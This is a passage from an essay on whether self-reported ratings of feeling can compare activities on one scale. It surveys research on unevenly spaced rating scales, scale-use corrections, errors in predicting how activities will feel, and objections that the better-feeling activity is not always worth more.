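The larger c is, the more the misery of the unhappiest people counts. Group A overtakes group B once c exceeds 2(0.60 − 0.50)/(0.68² − 0.59²), or about 1.75. Such a reversal is possible whenever the two groups' spreads differ, as they almost always do in real data. Bond and Lang's argument also holds if a true cardinal scale exists but nobody knows what it is.

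In an empirical appendix published in 2018, Bond and Lang retested nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children and national income, and found ways of re-spacing the answers that reversed them. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups report their happiness in the same way, and rejected that assumption every time. They point out that with only three possible answers, researchers can't tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. Similarly, higher happiness ratings at parties than at work could mean that people feel happier at parties or that they have lower standards there for calling themselves happy.

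Kaiser and Vendrik reply that some of these reversals are speculative. In the example of the two groups, A overtakes B only because of differences among people who gave the same answer. Nobody observed those differences, which follow from the assumed bell curve. I think this is a good reply to that example, but economists also relied on the curve to estimate averages.

Kaiser and Vendrik ask how unevenly the answers would have to be spaced to reverse a result, where a reversal is possible. In American data from 1973 to 2006, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose. As income rose, the share of "very happy" people fell about twice as fast as the share of "not too happy" people. Average happiness would have risen only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". That is possible, but no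 spacing of the three answers makes the rise statistically significant. *A Happy Probability* (2024) similarly argues that researchers should ask how close ratings are to cardinal, instead of whether they are ordinal or cardinal.

### How evenly people space their answers

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The participants then moved sliders, one for each possible answer, until the distances between the sliders matched how far apart they had considered the answers to be. The sliders started in random positions so that the display wouldn't suggest a spacing.

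Kaiser and Lepinteur score unevenness from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. The score is the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value. The 883 people who passed the checks on attention and understanding had an average score of 0.174 after adjustments. About 36% said they had wanted their steps to be equal, and very few people scored above 0.5. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

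Squaring the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 gives a score of about 0.19, close to the average person's, so the reversal of Monday and Tuesday is quite realistic for one woman's ratings. It threatens averages over thousands of people less, because people differ in where their steps are large, so some of the unevenness should cancel out.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being to test how much the results depend on the spacing between points on the rating scale. About 60% of the estimates can change direction if any spacing is allowed, and about 25% can if the spacing is about as uneven as people reported. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, those that were statistically significant at the 5% level almost never changed direction under plausible spacing.

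The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. For example, the amount of income that would make up for being unemployed varied substantially even under plausible spacing between steps on the scale. Close comparisons in the time-use surveys depend on such numbers, such as how much happiness makes up for the extra stress of child care. So unequal steps probably don't threaten the finding that socialising feels better than work, but they add to the doubt about whether child care feels better than relaxing.

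Kaiser and Lepinteur studied satisfaction with life, but people may space their ratings of a party or a meeting differently. People may also misjudge how they space their ratings. Someone who has never thought about the distance between a 6 and a 7 may make the steps equal because that looks sensible.

### Ratings and decisions to leave

Researchers can check people's ratings without relying on introspection by looking at what those people do later. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, from 1 to 7 in Britain and mostly from 0 to 10 elsewhere. Kaiser and Oswald looked at whether those people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital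 the following year.

In all four areas of life, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Each extra point of job satisfaction lowered the chance of leaving by roughly the same amount across the scale. The lines bent somewhat, most clearly for separation, but allowing for curves improved the predictions very little. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared the same person across years and adjusted for changes in income and family. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted departures better than a set of facts about income, education, family and work, though often by a small margin.

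Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people seem to sense a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Discourse on measurement* (2025) that this conclusion is unwarranted, because a number can predict things without measuring anything. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would probably predict arthritis, since fans of the band tend to be older, but nobody would take it as a measure of health. Bond and Lang make a similar point about test scores, which predict wages even though they only rank people.

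The comparison with the Beach Boys seems unfair in one way, since a low job rating plausibly reflects something that makes people leave. But as the comparison implies, a straight line between ratings and departures doesn't establish that equal steps in rating are equal steps in feeling. If satisfaction grew as the square of the rating, and the chance of leaving fell with the square root of satisfaction, the two curves would cancel and the graph of departures against ratings would be straight. It would be a coincidence for curves to cancel like this in four areas of life and three countries, unless people use all the scales in the same uneven way and also respond to satisfaction in the same way. The straight lines therefore make roughly equal steps more likely, without proving them.

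Departure rates reveal little about whether a 6 for one thing equals a 6 for another. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting. Only 1% to 2% of couples in the surveys separated in a typical year. If a 6 for a marriage predicts fewer departures than a 6 for a job, the marriage might be more satisfying, or it might be harder to leave. Each area of life has a different survey question and a different way of leaving, so departure rates can't put the ratings on a common scale. People also rated their jobs and marriages as a whole, rather than how they felt during an hour at work or an evening at home.

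### Correcting for how people use scales

Researchers can also try to measure people's standards directly. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. For example, people might rate how dark a grey square is. If they all see the same square, differences between their ratings reflect how they use the scale.

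The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* explains that the correction has two parts, one for where a person centres her answers and one for how widely she spreads them. Suppose Ana rates three squares 2, 4 and 6, and Ben rates the same squares 4, 5 and 6. Ben's answers equal 3 plus half of Ana's. If they each use the happiness scale the way they used the scale for the squares, his 5 for a dinner corresponds to a 4 from Ana.

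In a sample of about 3,350 people recruited online, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in how people used rating scales, some general and others specific to one aspect of well-being. The specific differences could mislead anyone comparing activities. A woman who lowers her standard for happiness at the office probably doesn't lower her standard for greyness, so her ratings of grey squares wouldn't reveal the change.

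Researchers can also test how people use a rating scale by asking them to rate invented people in short stories, known as anchoring vignettes, on the same question they answer about themselves. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues reported asking people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher. But they also gave higher ratings to invented characters with little influence, and after King and colleagues corrected for this, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher. The method assumes that each person rates the characters by the same standard as themselves, and that everyone understands the stories in the same way.

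To use vignettes for activities, a researcher would have to describe a meeting and a party that were equally pleasant and see whether people rated them the same. But she would first need to know which meetings are as pleasant as which parties, and the ratings are supposed to measure that.

Another approach is to fix the top of the scale. Stevens remarked that people easily understand a sentence about a large mouse running up the trunk of a small elephant, because "large" adjusts to whatever it describes. "Very pleasant" may adjust in the same way. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk and her colleagues therefore used a line whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, so that people rate a bitter taste against pain and bright light as well as other tastes. Words such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong" are spaced unevenly along the line, based on earlier volunteers' judgments of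 intensity. A version for pleasure runs from the strongest imaginable disliking of any kind to the strongest imaginable liking of any kind.

Such a scale might stop the woman from judging meetings only against other meetings. But two people may still mean different things by the top of the line, since someone who has had kidney stones may imagine a worse pain than someone who hasn't. That matters little when the woman is comparing her own activities. A bigger worry is that the instructions require her to compare pleasures of different kinds. If Aristotle's followers are right that she can't make this comparison, she may still mark the line because the researcher asked her to.

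*Decreased physical activity with subjective pleasure is associated with avoidance behaviors* describes a similar method that uses memories. On the first day, participants chose activities from their own past to stand for 0, 50 and 100 on a scale of pleasure. For the rest of the week, they rated each hour's main activity against those examples, whether it was work, housework, exercise or time with others. Each person then has one standard for the whole week, provided that she remembers her examples accurately and keeps them in mind. The steps from 0 to 50 and from 50 to 100 are equal only if her example for 50 was halfway in pleasure between the other two.

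### Measurement invariance

Psychologists say that a measure is invariant between two situations if people who feel the same would give the same answers in both, apart from random error. A simple model is

rating = a + b × feeling + error.

Here a is the rating people give when the feeling is zero, and b is how much the rating rises per unit of feeling. Suppose that a is 0 at parties and 1 at work, and b is 1 in both. A rating of 5 then means a feeling of 5 at a party but 4 at work. If b were 0.5 at work, a one-point difference between two meetings would mean twice as large a difference in feeling as a one-point difference between two parties. To compare average feelings at work and at parties, researchers need a and b to be the same in both.

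Researchers can't observe a feeling directly, so they ask several questions about it and look at how the answers go together. In Krueger's groups of activities, people were about equally happy during work-like activities and chores, but found the work-like activities more interesting. If interest and happiness were treated as two measures of a single pleasantness, work-like activities would be more pleasant than chores by the first measure but about equally pleasant by the second. A formal test would show whether this difference was larger than a single underlying feeling could explain.

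The test is harder with experience sampling, because the meaning of a person's answers may change several times a day. In 2019, Leonie Vogelsmeier and colleagues developed latent Markov factor analysis for such data, which groups moments by how the answers to different questions vary together. If a woman's working hours fell mostly into one group and her free time into another, researchers would have a reason not to compare her average ratings for the two directly.

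Even this method can miss a change of standard. Suppose she starts rating more generously at work and adds one point each to "happy", "relaxed" and "interested". The relationships among the three answers stay the same, so her ratings look exactly as they would if she had felt better at work.

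## Whether people can predict how activities will feel

Ratings describe feelings that someone has already had. A woman deciding on Thursday whether to spend Saturday working or with friends has to compare how she expects each to feel. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. If her forecasts are wrong, she may choose the activity that would feel worse, and an economist who infers from her choice which one feels better will draw the wrong conclusion.

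Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's 2003 review *Affective Forecasting* divides a forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotions it will involve, how intense it will be and how long it will last. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad. But a choice between two pleasant ways to spend a Saturday depends on intensity and duration, which people predict less accurately.

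### Overestimated reactions

In 1998, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues reported several studies in which people expected events to affect them more than the events did. In one, some participants read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the whole article and reported feeling less bad than the first group had predicted. Researchers have found similar errors in predictions about break-ups, tenure decisions and elections, and they call this tendency the impact bias.

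One cause is that people think too much about the event and too little about what else will be happening. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Their forecasts improved when they first considered what else would occupy them in the following days. Similarly, the woman planning her Saturday may picture her friends and the food but not the bus ride or the unfinished report she will remember over lunch. People also underestimate how quickly they will adapt.

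Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that some of the error comes from how researchers ask their questions. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days after it. Once the event has happened, they ask people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Someone who has just imagined her candidate winning may think the first question is about the win, so she predicts how happy she will feel about the win and later reports how happy she feels overall.

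To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students before and after the 2008 American presidential election. If Obama won, his supporters expected their happiness to be about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, and McCain's supporters expected theirs to be about 3. Students made the same predictions whether they were asked about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. After the election, students who rated their general happiness gave more moderate answers than they had predicted. Among those who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters felt as they had expected, and Obama's felt slightly happier than expected.

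Students' predicted and actual happiness had a correlation of 0.89 when the later question was about the election result, and 0.30 when it was about happiness in general. The 0.89 is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it seems, because students who knew which candidate they supported could predict whether they would be pleased or disappointed. This alone would produce a high correlation in a sample with two opposed camps.

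In another group, at least 75% of students who answered the general question said they thought it was about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent this misunderstanding in a study of exam grades by first asking some students how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students predicted an average general happiness of 7.38 after an unexpectedly high grade, compared with 8.44 for students who were asked only the usual question.

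Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. They measured the gap between forecast and experience in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 a large one. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 when the later question was general and came after a delay, but by 0.37 when it mentioned the event. When the question came right after the event, the gap was 0.16 or less.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. When they recoded the studies, they found that people overestimated by 0.50 even when the question came immediately and mentioned the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues objected in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that the recoding was selective,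 and that under either coding, forecasts were still least accurate for general questions asked after a delay.

The researchers then ran a new version of the experiment with the newspaper article. Forecasters predicted they would feel bad at a level of 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 for readers who first answered the two questions about the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. A short distraction before the rating was enough to make a fairly good forecast look poor.

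People may be better at predicting how dinner or a run will feel than how a promotion will affect them months later, because they usually pay some attention to an activity while doing it. But their minds also wander. *Misestimation of Future Feelings* distinguishes the intensity of an emotion from how often a person feels it and from her overall mood. A survey rating of how happy someone felt during dinner measures something closer to mood, so it also reflects whatever else was bothering her.

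### Comparing two options and living with one

People often compare options side by side but then experience only the one they chose. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that this leads people to exaggerate some differences. Someone with two job offers can see that $70,000 is more than $60,000. Once she has taken a job, she has only one salary, and she may know that it is good without much sense of how good. The difference between an interesting job and a tedious one is easier to feel, because she can notice that she is bored without comparing her job to another.

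Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with each of four sales figures. The others each saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Students comparing all four | Students who saw one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
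| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw one sales figure were much happier with some sales than with none, but beyond that the number of sales made little difference to them. Students who compared all four figures expected the number to matter a great deal. The pattern disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, since students know how good a B is without comparing it with other grades.

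The choice between the jobs shows how this could lead to a mistake. Suppose the interesting work will add 3 points to the woman's happiness, as she expects. She also expects the extra $10,000 to add 4 points, but it will add only 1. She takes the tedious job and ends up 2 points less happy than the interesting job would have made her. This mistake can happen with only two options, unlike the reversals that a third option can cause.

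Hsee and Zhang tested a similar choice with 243 students in China. The options were to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students choosing for themselves, 65% chose to write about a failure and eat the larger chocolate. Other students received one of the options without knowing about the alternative. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. They enjoyed the two sizes of chocolate about equally.

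But the choosers' forecasts don't fully explain their choice. After choosing, they predicted how each task and each chocolate would feel on its own. Adding their average predictions gives 2.17 + 1.02 = 3.19 for the success option and −0.96 + 2.31 = 1.35 for the failure option, so most students picked the option with the lower predicted total. Individual forecasts can differ from the average, but the students may also have followed a simple rule, such as taking the bigger reward. Hsee and Zhang list such rules among the other causes of poor choices.

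The evidence that people exaggerate differences when predicting their feelings is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, it reproduced the result about the poems, but not the result that people overestimated how much the number of pleasant or unpleasant words they read would affect their feelings. The successful replication asked people to imagine book sales, while the original word experiment also measured how people felt after a real task.

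The poem result may also depend on how people use the rating scale. Students who compared all four figures rated 80 copies below the midpoint, while students who saw only "80 copies" rated it well above. The first group may really have expected to be disappointed, or they may have given a low number only to leave room for 160 and 240.

### Talking to strangers

Differences between activities are mostly differences in kind, which Hsee and Zhang thought people could predict fairly well. But a 2014 study found a large error in commuters' predictions of one such difference. Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked train and bus passengers in the Chicago area to talk to a stranger, sit alone or travel as they normally would. Those who talked had the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only predicted how each journey would feel, expected to enjoy solitude more than conversation.

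Part of the explanation was that commuters misjudged the strangers. According to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*, they thought only about 40% of strangers would be willing to talk, but everyone participants approached did. The British Psychological Society notes that introverts enjoyed talking as much as extraverts did. It adds that each person had only one conversation, and regular commuters may avoid talking because they don't want to be stuck with the same companion every morning. If so, a commuter could misjudge how a single conversation would feel and still have a good reason not to start it.

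In *Hello, stranger?* (2021), London commuters again enjoyed their journeys more when they talked to a stranger, but this time commuters also predicted that they would. The manuscript, *Hello Stranger*, adds that they expected trying to have a conversation to be less pleasant than having one. So people may rank two activities correctly and still avoid the better one because they dread starting it. A single forecast for "talking to a stranger" wouldn't show this, because it doesn't separate starting the conversation from having it.

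Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations and experiences of screen time, social interaction, and solitude*, compared how people expected to feel with how people felt. They asked 314 people on a university campus to imagine spending seven minutes on each of three activities and predict how they would feel. A separate group of 210 students did all three activities in a laboratory. Both groups rated the same four positive and four negative feelings from 0 to 100, and the table gives the averages.

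| | Positive, forecast | Positive, experienced | Negative, forecast | Negative, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a stranger | 51.8 | 61.4 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
| Using a phone | 33.0 | 41.8 | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| Sitting alone and thinking | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 26.6 |

The forecasters ranked the activities correctly by positive feeling, but they were too pessimistic about all three. They underestimated the positive feelings from talking by nearly 10 points and those from sitting alone by only about 1. The forecasters and the students in the laboratory were different people, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. The strangers were research assistants, who may have been better company than most strangers.

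In a later experiment, 107 students tried five activities and then ranked them by preference. They reported more positive and less negative feeling after talking to a stranger than after texting, yet they ranked texting higher. A forecasting error can't explain this ranking, because they had just done both. They may have forgotten how each activity felt, or cared more about hearing from their friends than about being in a good mood.

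### Beliefs about work and cars

People often predict how an activity will feel from a general belief about it, and such beliefs can persist despite a lot of contrary experience. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre (1989) had 78 workers carry pagers for a week and report what they were doing, and how it felt, whenever the pager went off. The workers had high challenges and high skills about half the time at work but less than a fifth of the time at leisure. These are the conditions for what Csikszentmihalyi called "flow", absorption in a task that is demanding but within one's abilities. Most aspects of the workers' experience were better under those conditions. Yet they wished to be doing something else more often at work than at leisure, however good the experience was.

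Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people follow a cultural belief that work is a burden and ignore what they feel. But flow differs from pleasantness. Bryson and MacKerron's app users were less happy and less relaxed at work than during almost anything else, so workers who want to leave may be judging their own feelings correctly. They may also be both absorbed and tired. Ryle held that enjoying an activity includes not wanting to do anything else, so on his account a worker who is absorbed but wants to go home isn't fully enjoying her work.

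Norbert Schwarz, Daniel Kahneman and Jing Xu (2009) described a clearer conflict between belief and experience. When researchers asked drivers how they usually felt while driving, owners of more expensive cars reported better feelings. The car's value made no difference to how drivers said they had felt on their most recent drive to work, but it did matter for their last drive just for fun. A driver who thinks about her car in general notices its seats and engine, but on the way to work she is thinking about the traffic or her first meeting. The car therefore improves her mood mainly on the few trips when she is paying attention to it.

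Krueger and colleagues cite this research as a reason to ask about specific episodes. They add that people who rate an activity in general may recall only its best or worst moments, and that parents may worry an interviewer will think badly of them if they say they don't enjoy child care. Similarly, if a buyer imagines a drive along the coast when deciding how much extra to pay for a luxury car, that amount is a poor guide to how the car will feel on 200 trips to the office.

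### Mood and the next activity

Forecasts may also matter less at some times than at others. In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues asked whether people's present mood affects what they do next. Users of a French-language phone app rated their mood from 0 to 100 at random times and chose what they were doing from a list of 25 activities. The analysis covered 245,006 responses from 28,212 people.

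Taquet and colleagues' results seemed to support the idea that people seek pleasure when they feel bad and do useful but unpleasant things when they feel good. They also considered two other possibilities. People might improve their mood whenever they are free to, in which case their present mood would not predict what they do, or they might seek pleasure when they feel either very good or very bad. The odds that someone would later play sport were about 13% higher when their mood was 10 points lower, and the odds of working later were about 5% higher when it was 10 points higher. In the paper's example, an average person has a 4.32% chance of walking in nature on a Sunday afternoon if her mood that morning was 10, but 2.08% if it was 90.

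If this is right, a woman who gives up a run to clean her flat on a good day might refuse the same trade on a bad one. Her choices would then imply two different values for a run relative to a clean flat, even if she predicted perfectly how each would feel.

But the statistical method could produce this pattern by itself, because it compares people who had the same mood *after* the activity. Suppose that people toss a coin to decide whether to play sport, that sport raises mood by 10 points, and that nothing else changes mood. Among those who end the afternoon at 60, the ones who played sport must have started at 50, and the others at 60. Low mood seems to lead people to play sport, even though they decided by coin toss. Housework that lowers mood by 10 points would produce the opposite pattern, since people who cleaned and ended at 60 must have started at 70. Taquet and colleagues reported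 these same two patterns.

A related study by some of the same researchers had a similar problem. It found that happier people were more likely to be alone a few hours later. Timon Elmer found the opposite in the raw data and traced the published result to the way the researchers had built their model, as he recounts in the University of Groningen's *Reanalyzing openly available data*. The researchers' own later figures, in *Happiness and Social Behavior* (2021), also change direction depending on the model. A 10-point rise in happiness went with about 5% lower odds of being alone later when the model did not adjust for happiness at other times, but about 3% higher odds when it held later happiness constant.

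Quoidbach, Dercon and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Happiness and the Propensity to Interact With Other People*, their reply to Elmer, that the effect of a passing mood may appear only when researchers take measurements close together. That is possible, but for now the claim that people do chores because they feel good is much less secure than the size of the 2016 study suggests. Settling the question would take an experiment in which researchers change people's moods and then observe what they do.

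Taquet and colleagues also found that the day or the time predicted working, commuting and housework better than mood did. This fits with most people working when their employers expect them to, and it is another reason not to treat an hour at work as a sign that someone expected to enjoy it more than the alternatives.

### Errors and exchange rates

These errors are evidence that people have poor access to a common scale of feeling, not that there is no scale and so nothing definite to predict. A forecast can be wrong only if it can be compared with the experience. If the Chicago commuters were wrong to expect more pleasure from solitude, then a conversation and a quiet journey must be comparable in pleasantness.

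This argument works only for errors about which of two activities will feel better. If a woman expects to enjoy dinner at a level of 5 and enjoys it at 6, describing her error requires a scale for dinners, but not one that also includes runs. Someone who agrees with Aristotle that each activity has its own pleasure can accept that she misjudged her dinner. They can also say that the commuters rated two unlike pleasures on one scale because the researchers asked for a number. So forecasting errors are compatible with a common scale but don't prove that there is one.

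The errors are a bigger problem for the idea that choices reveal how much better one activity feels than another. In the earlier example, dinner is worth 6 points an hour above neutral and a run is worth 3, so an hour of dinner is worth two hours of running. Even if the woman always chooses what she expects to enjoy most, the exchange rate an observer would infer from her choices depends on the kind of error in her forecasts.

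| Error in her forecasts | Dinner | Run | Hours of running she would accept for an hour of dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Both half as high again | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Both too high by 3 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Dinner too low by 1, run too high by 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

Her choices give the right rate only if she exaggerates how both activities will feel by the same proportion. But people seem to overestimate the effect of a higher salary and underestimate the effect of a conversation.

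Leckfor and colleagues' averages allow a rough check of how much this matters. The forecasts imply that replacing solitary thinking with a conversation adds 5.7 times as much positive feeling as replacing it with using a phone, but in the experienced ratings the ratio is only 2.7. If we subtract negative feelings from positive ones, however, the ratios are nearly the same, at 2.3 for the forecasts and 2.5 for the experienced ratings. Whether the forecasters got the ratio wrong therefore depends on how much a point of negative feeling counts, which was also the unsettled question about child care and relaxing.

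The Happier Lives Institute argues that if poor intuitions about happiness cause people to overlook some problems, researchers need data on happiness to see how serious those problems are. The same reasoning applies to how a person spends her time. A researcher could correct the woman's choices for her forecasting errors only after measuring the error for each activity. To measure it, the researcher would have to ask her how dinner and the run actually felt, and get answers on a single scale. Those answers would already give the exchange rate, so the researcher would not need to infer it from the woman's choices.

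## Whether the activity that feels better is worth more

Even if researchers built a perfect meter of pleasantness, a higher reading might not mean that an activity was worth more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, separates the question of whether all kinds of happiness fit on one scale from the question of whether only happiness matters. Someone could think that pleasure is the only good thing but comes in kinds that no scale can compare, or could accept the meter's readings and still care about knowledge or loyalty for their own sake.

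Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Stock said the pills would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He values the joy, but thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He adds that happiness could be the most important result of everything we do without being the only one that matters.

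### Pleasure and reward

Paid work is a familiar example of an activity that seems more valuable than it feels. It ranked near the bottom in the surveys of momentary feeling, yet people with jobs report greater overall happiness than people without them. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics of their time-use surveys, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) accept this finding and add that employed people also spend a smaller share of their time in an unpleasant state (a lower U-index). So a job may improve how people feel during the rest of the day, although people with and without jobs also differ in other ways.

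White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, asked 625 members of a German internet panel to rate the previous day's episodes for both feelings and thoughts. Their pleasure score was the average of two positive feelings minus the average of four negative ones. Their reward score averaged six other ratings, including how focused and competent people felt, whether the activity seemed worthwhile and meaningful, and whether it was useful to others. The table shows how some activities compared with the average.

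| | More rewarding | Less rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasurable | Exercise, socialising, prayer | Watching television, eating |
| Less pleasurable | Work, housework | Commuting, washing and dressing |

Work scored highest for reward, and the British Psychological Society notes that time with children scored nearly as high. What people were doing explained 23% of the variation in reward but only 7% of the variation in pleasure. Activities therefore differ more in how worthwhile people find them than in how pleasant they are.

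The reward score combines different qualities, since a person can be focused and competent while doing something pointless. People may also call unpleasant work rewarding to justify the time they spend on it. But White and Dolan also asked how satisfied people were with each episode, all things considered. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in those answers, and adding the reward score explained another 7%. People seem to consider something besides pleasure when they judge an episode, but pleasure counts for more.

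### Choosing to be less happy

People also say they would choose things they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people in the United States pairs of imaginary options. Most said both which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied, and the two answers agreed 83% of the time.

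When people chose the option they expected to make them less happy, they often did so for more money or a more practical career. One question was a choice between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but chose the one with more money, while only 1% did the reverse. Students chose between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career. Of those who expected one path to make them happier than the other, 35% expected more happiness from the passion but chose the practical career. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where only enjoyment should matter, and just 5% gave conflicting answers.

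The researchers asked some students about happiness in their life as a whole and others about the first few minutes after choosing. Answers about happiness and choice conflicted equally often in both groups, 22% of the time on average, so the students do not seem to have been giving up happiness now to have more of it later. After a person's own happiness, the best predictors of choice were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. But together, all 11 considerations other than the person's own happiness raised the share of variation in choice that the researchers could explain only from 38% to 41%.

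The choices were imaginary, and asking the same person both questions may encourage her to give different answers. When separate groups each answered one of the questions, the average gap between choice and expected happiness was about a third smaller. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, can also say that people who choose less happiness are making a mistake. I find that easier to believe when someone gives up happiness for status than when she gives it up for her family.

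### Objections to accounts of time built on feeling

Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, makes a similar criticism of the time-use surveys. He argues that a record of momentary happiness leaves out meaning, wisdom, values and what people are able to do. His father spent part of the Second World War in a French prison camp, so hungry that he ate worms and chewed shoe leather. His father later called that time the peak experience of his life, because he had survived by his wits among a small group of men who depended on each other. Loewenstein admits that people forget past misery, but he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss his father's judgment entirely.

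He also describes a Thanksgiving in Florida that he and his wife spent largely caring for her ailing father. Those days would have scored very badly on the U-index. Yet his wife and her siblings were showing their love for their father, and none of them would have thought the score described their holiday. Since adult care scored worst in the American survey, Loewenstein asks whether we could improve welfare by spending less time looking after our parents. He doubts that adding the parents' happiness to the calculation would always make up for the carers' loss, since some parents may not know that someone is caring for them.

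Another of Loewenstein's examples is less convincing. He and two colleagues followed 71 patients after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag. Over six months, patients whose colostomies were permanent became happier. Those whose colostomies might be reversible became less happy on one measure and stayed about the same on another. Loewenstein says doctors obviously shouldn't stop performing the reversible kind. A hedonist can agree, because those patients may have many happier years once surgeons reverse the operation. A hedonist has more trouble explaining why people who have adapted almost completely to a disability still say they would pay a lot of money, or risk death, to be rid of it.

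Cutler (2009), in *Measuring National Well-Being*, objects that time accounts record the unpleasantness of work but leave out the goods that wages buy. In his example, a man who stops smoking to live longer gives lower ratings because he misses his cigarettes, but the ratings don't include his satisfaction at knowing he has done the right thing. Cutler also uses a survey of 19,029 Americans to show that the parts of life don't contribute to happiness independently. People who were dissatisfied with their family and friends gained little overall happiness from being satisfied with their job, health or finances.

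A better measure of feeling could answer much of Cutler's objection. If wages pay for a more comfortable home, the comfort should show up in how people feel there, even though the survey won't count it as a benefit of work. If the former smoker enjoys knowing that he did the right thing, a perfect measure would include that enjoyment. But even a perfect measure wouldn't answer Loewenstein's objection, because he doesn't think the value of caring for a parent consists in anyone's enjoyment.

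Krueger and colleagues reply that they never offered a complete measure of well-being and had already said that theirs left out meaning and fulfilment. *Developments in the measurement of subjective well-being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) had likewise said that such surveys measure how people perceive their experiences, not utility as economists usually understand it. In the rejoinder, they say that the U-index captures "a good deal of what makes life miserable", and that they wouldn't expect governments to try to minimise it. This answers the charge that they mistook pleasant time for a good life, but it also means that the U-index can't be used to judge whether an unpleasant hour was worthwhile.

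Both sides were willing to ask people about that directly. Loewenstein suggests asking whether an hour was a "valuable use of time", so that a carer or a mountaineer could say yes without claiming to have enjoyed it. But he admits that someone who earns a lot in a job she hates might not know how to answer, because she would have to decide whether the question was about her income or her day.

### Grief and the pill

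In these examples, people put up with a bad feeling for the sake of something else. The widow who refuses a pill for her grief seems to want the feeling itself, although it is painful. Her case gives an argument against treating pleasantness as a measure of worth:

1. Calm would feel better than grief at her husband's funeral.
2. If the better feeling were always worth more, she would have good reason to take a safe pill that replaced her grief with calm.
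3. Few mourners would take it, and they don't seem to be making a mistake.
4. So the better feeling isn't always worth more.

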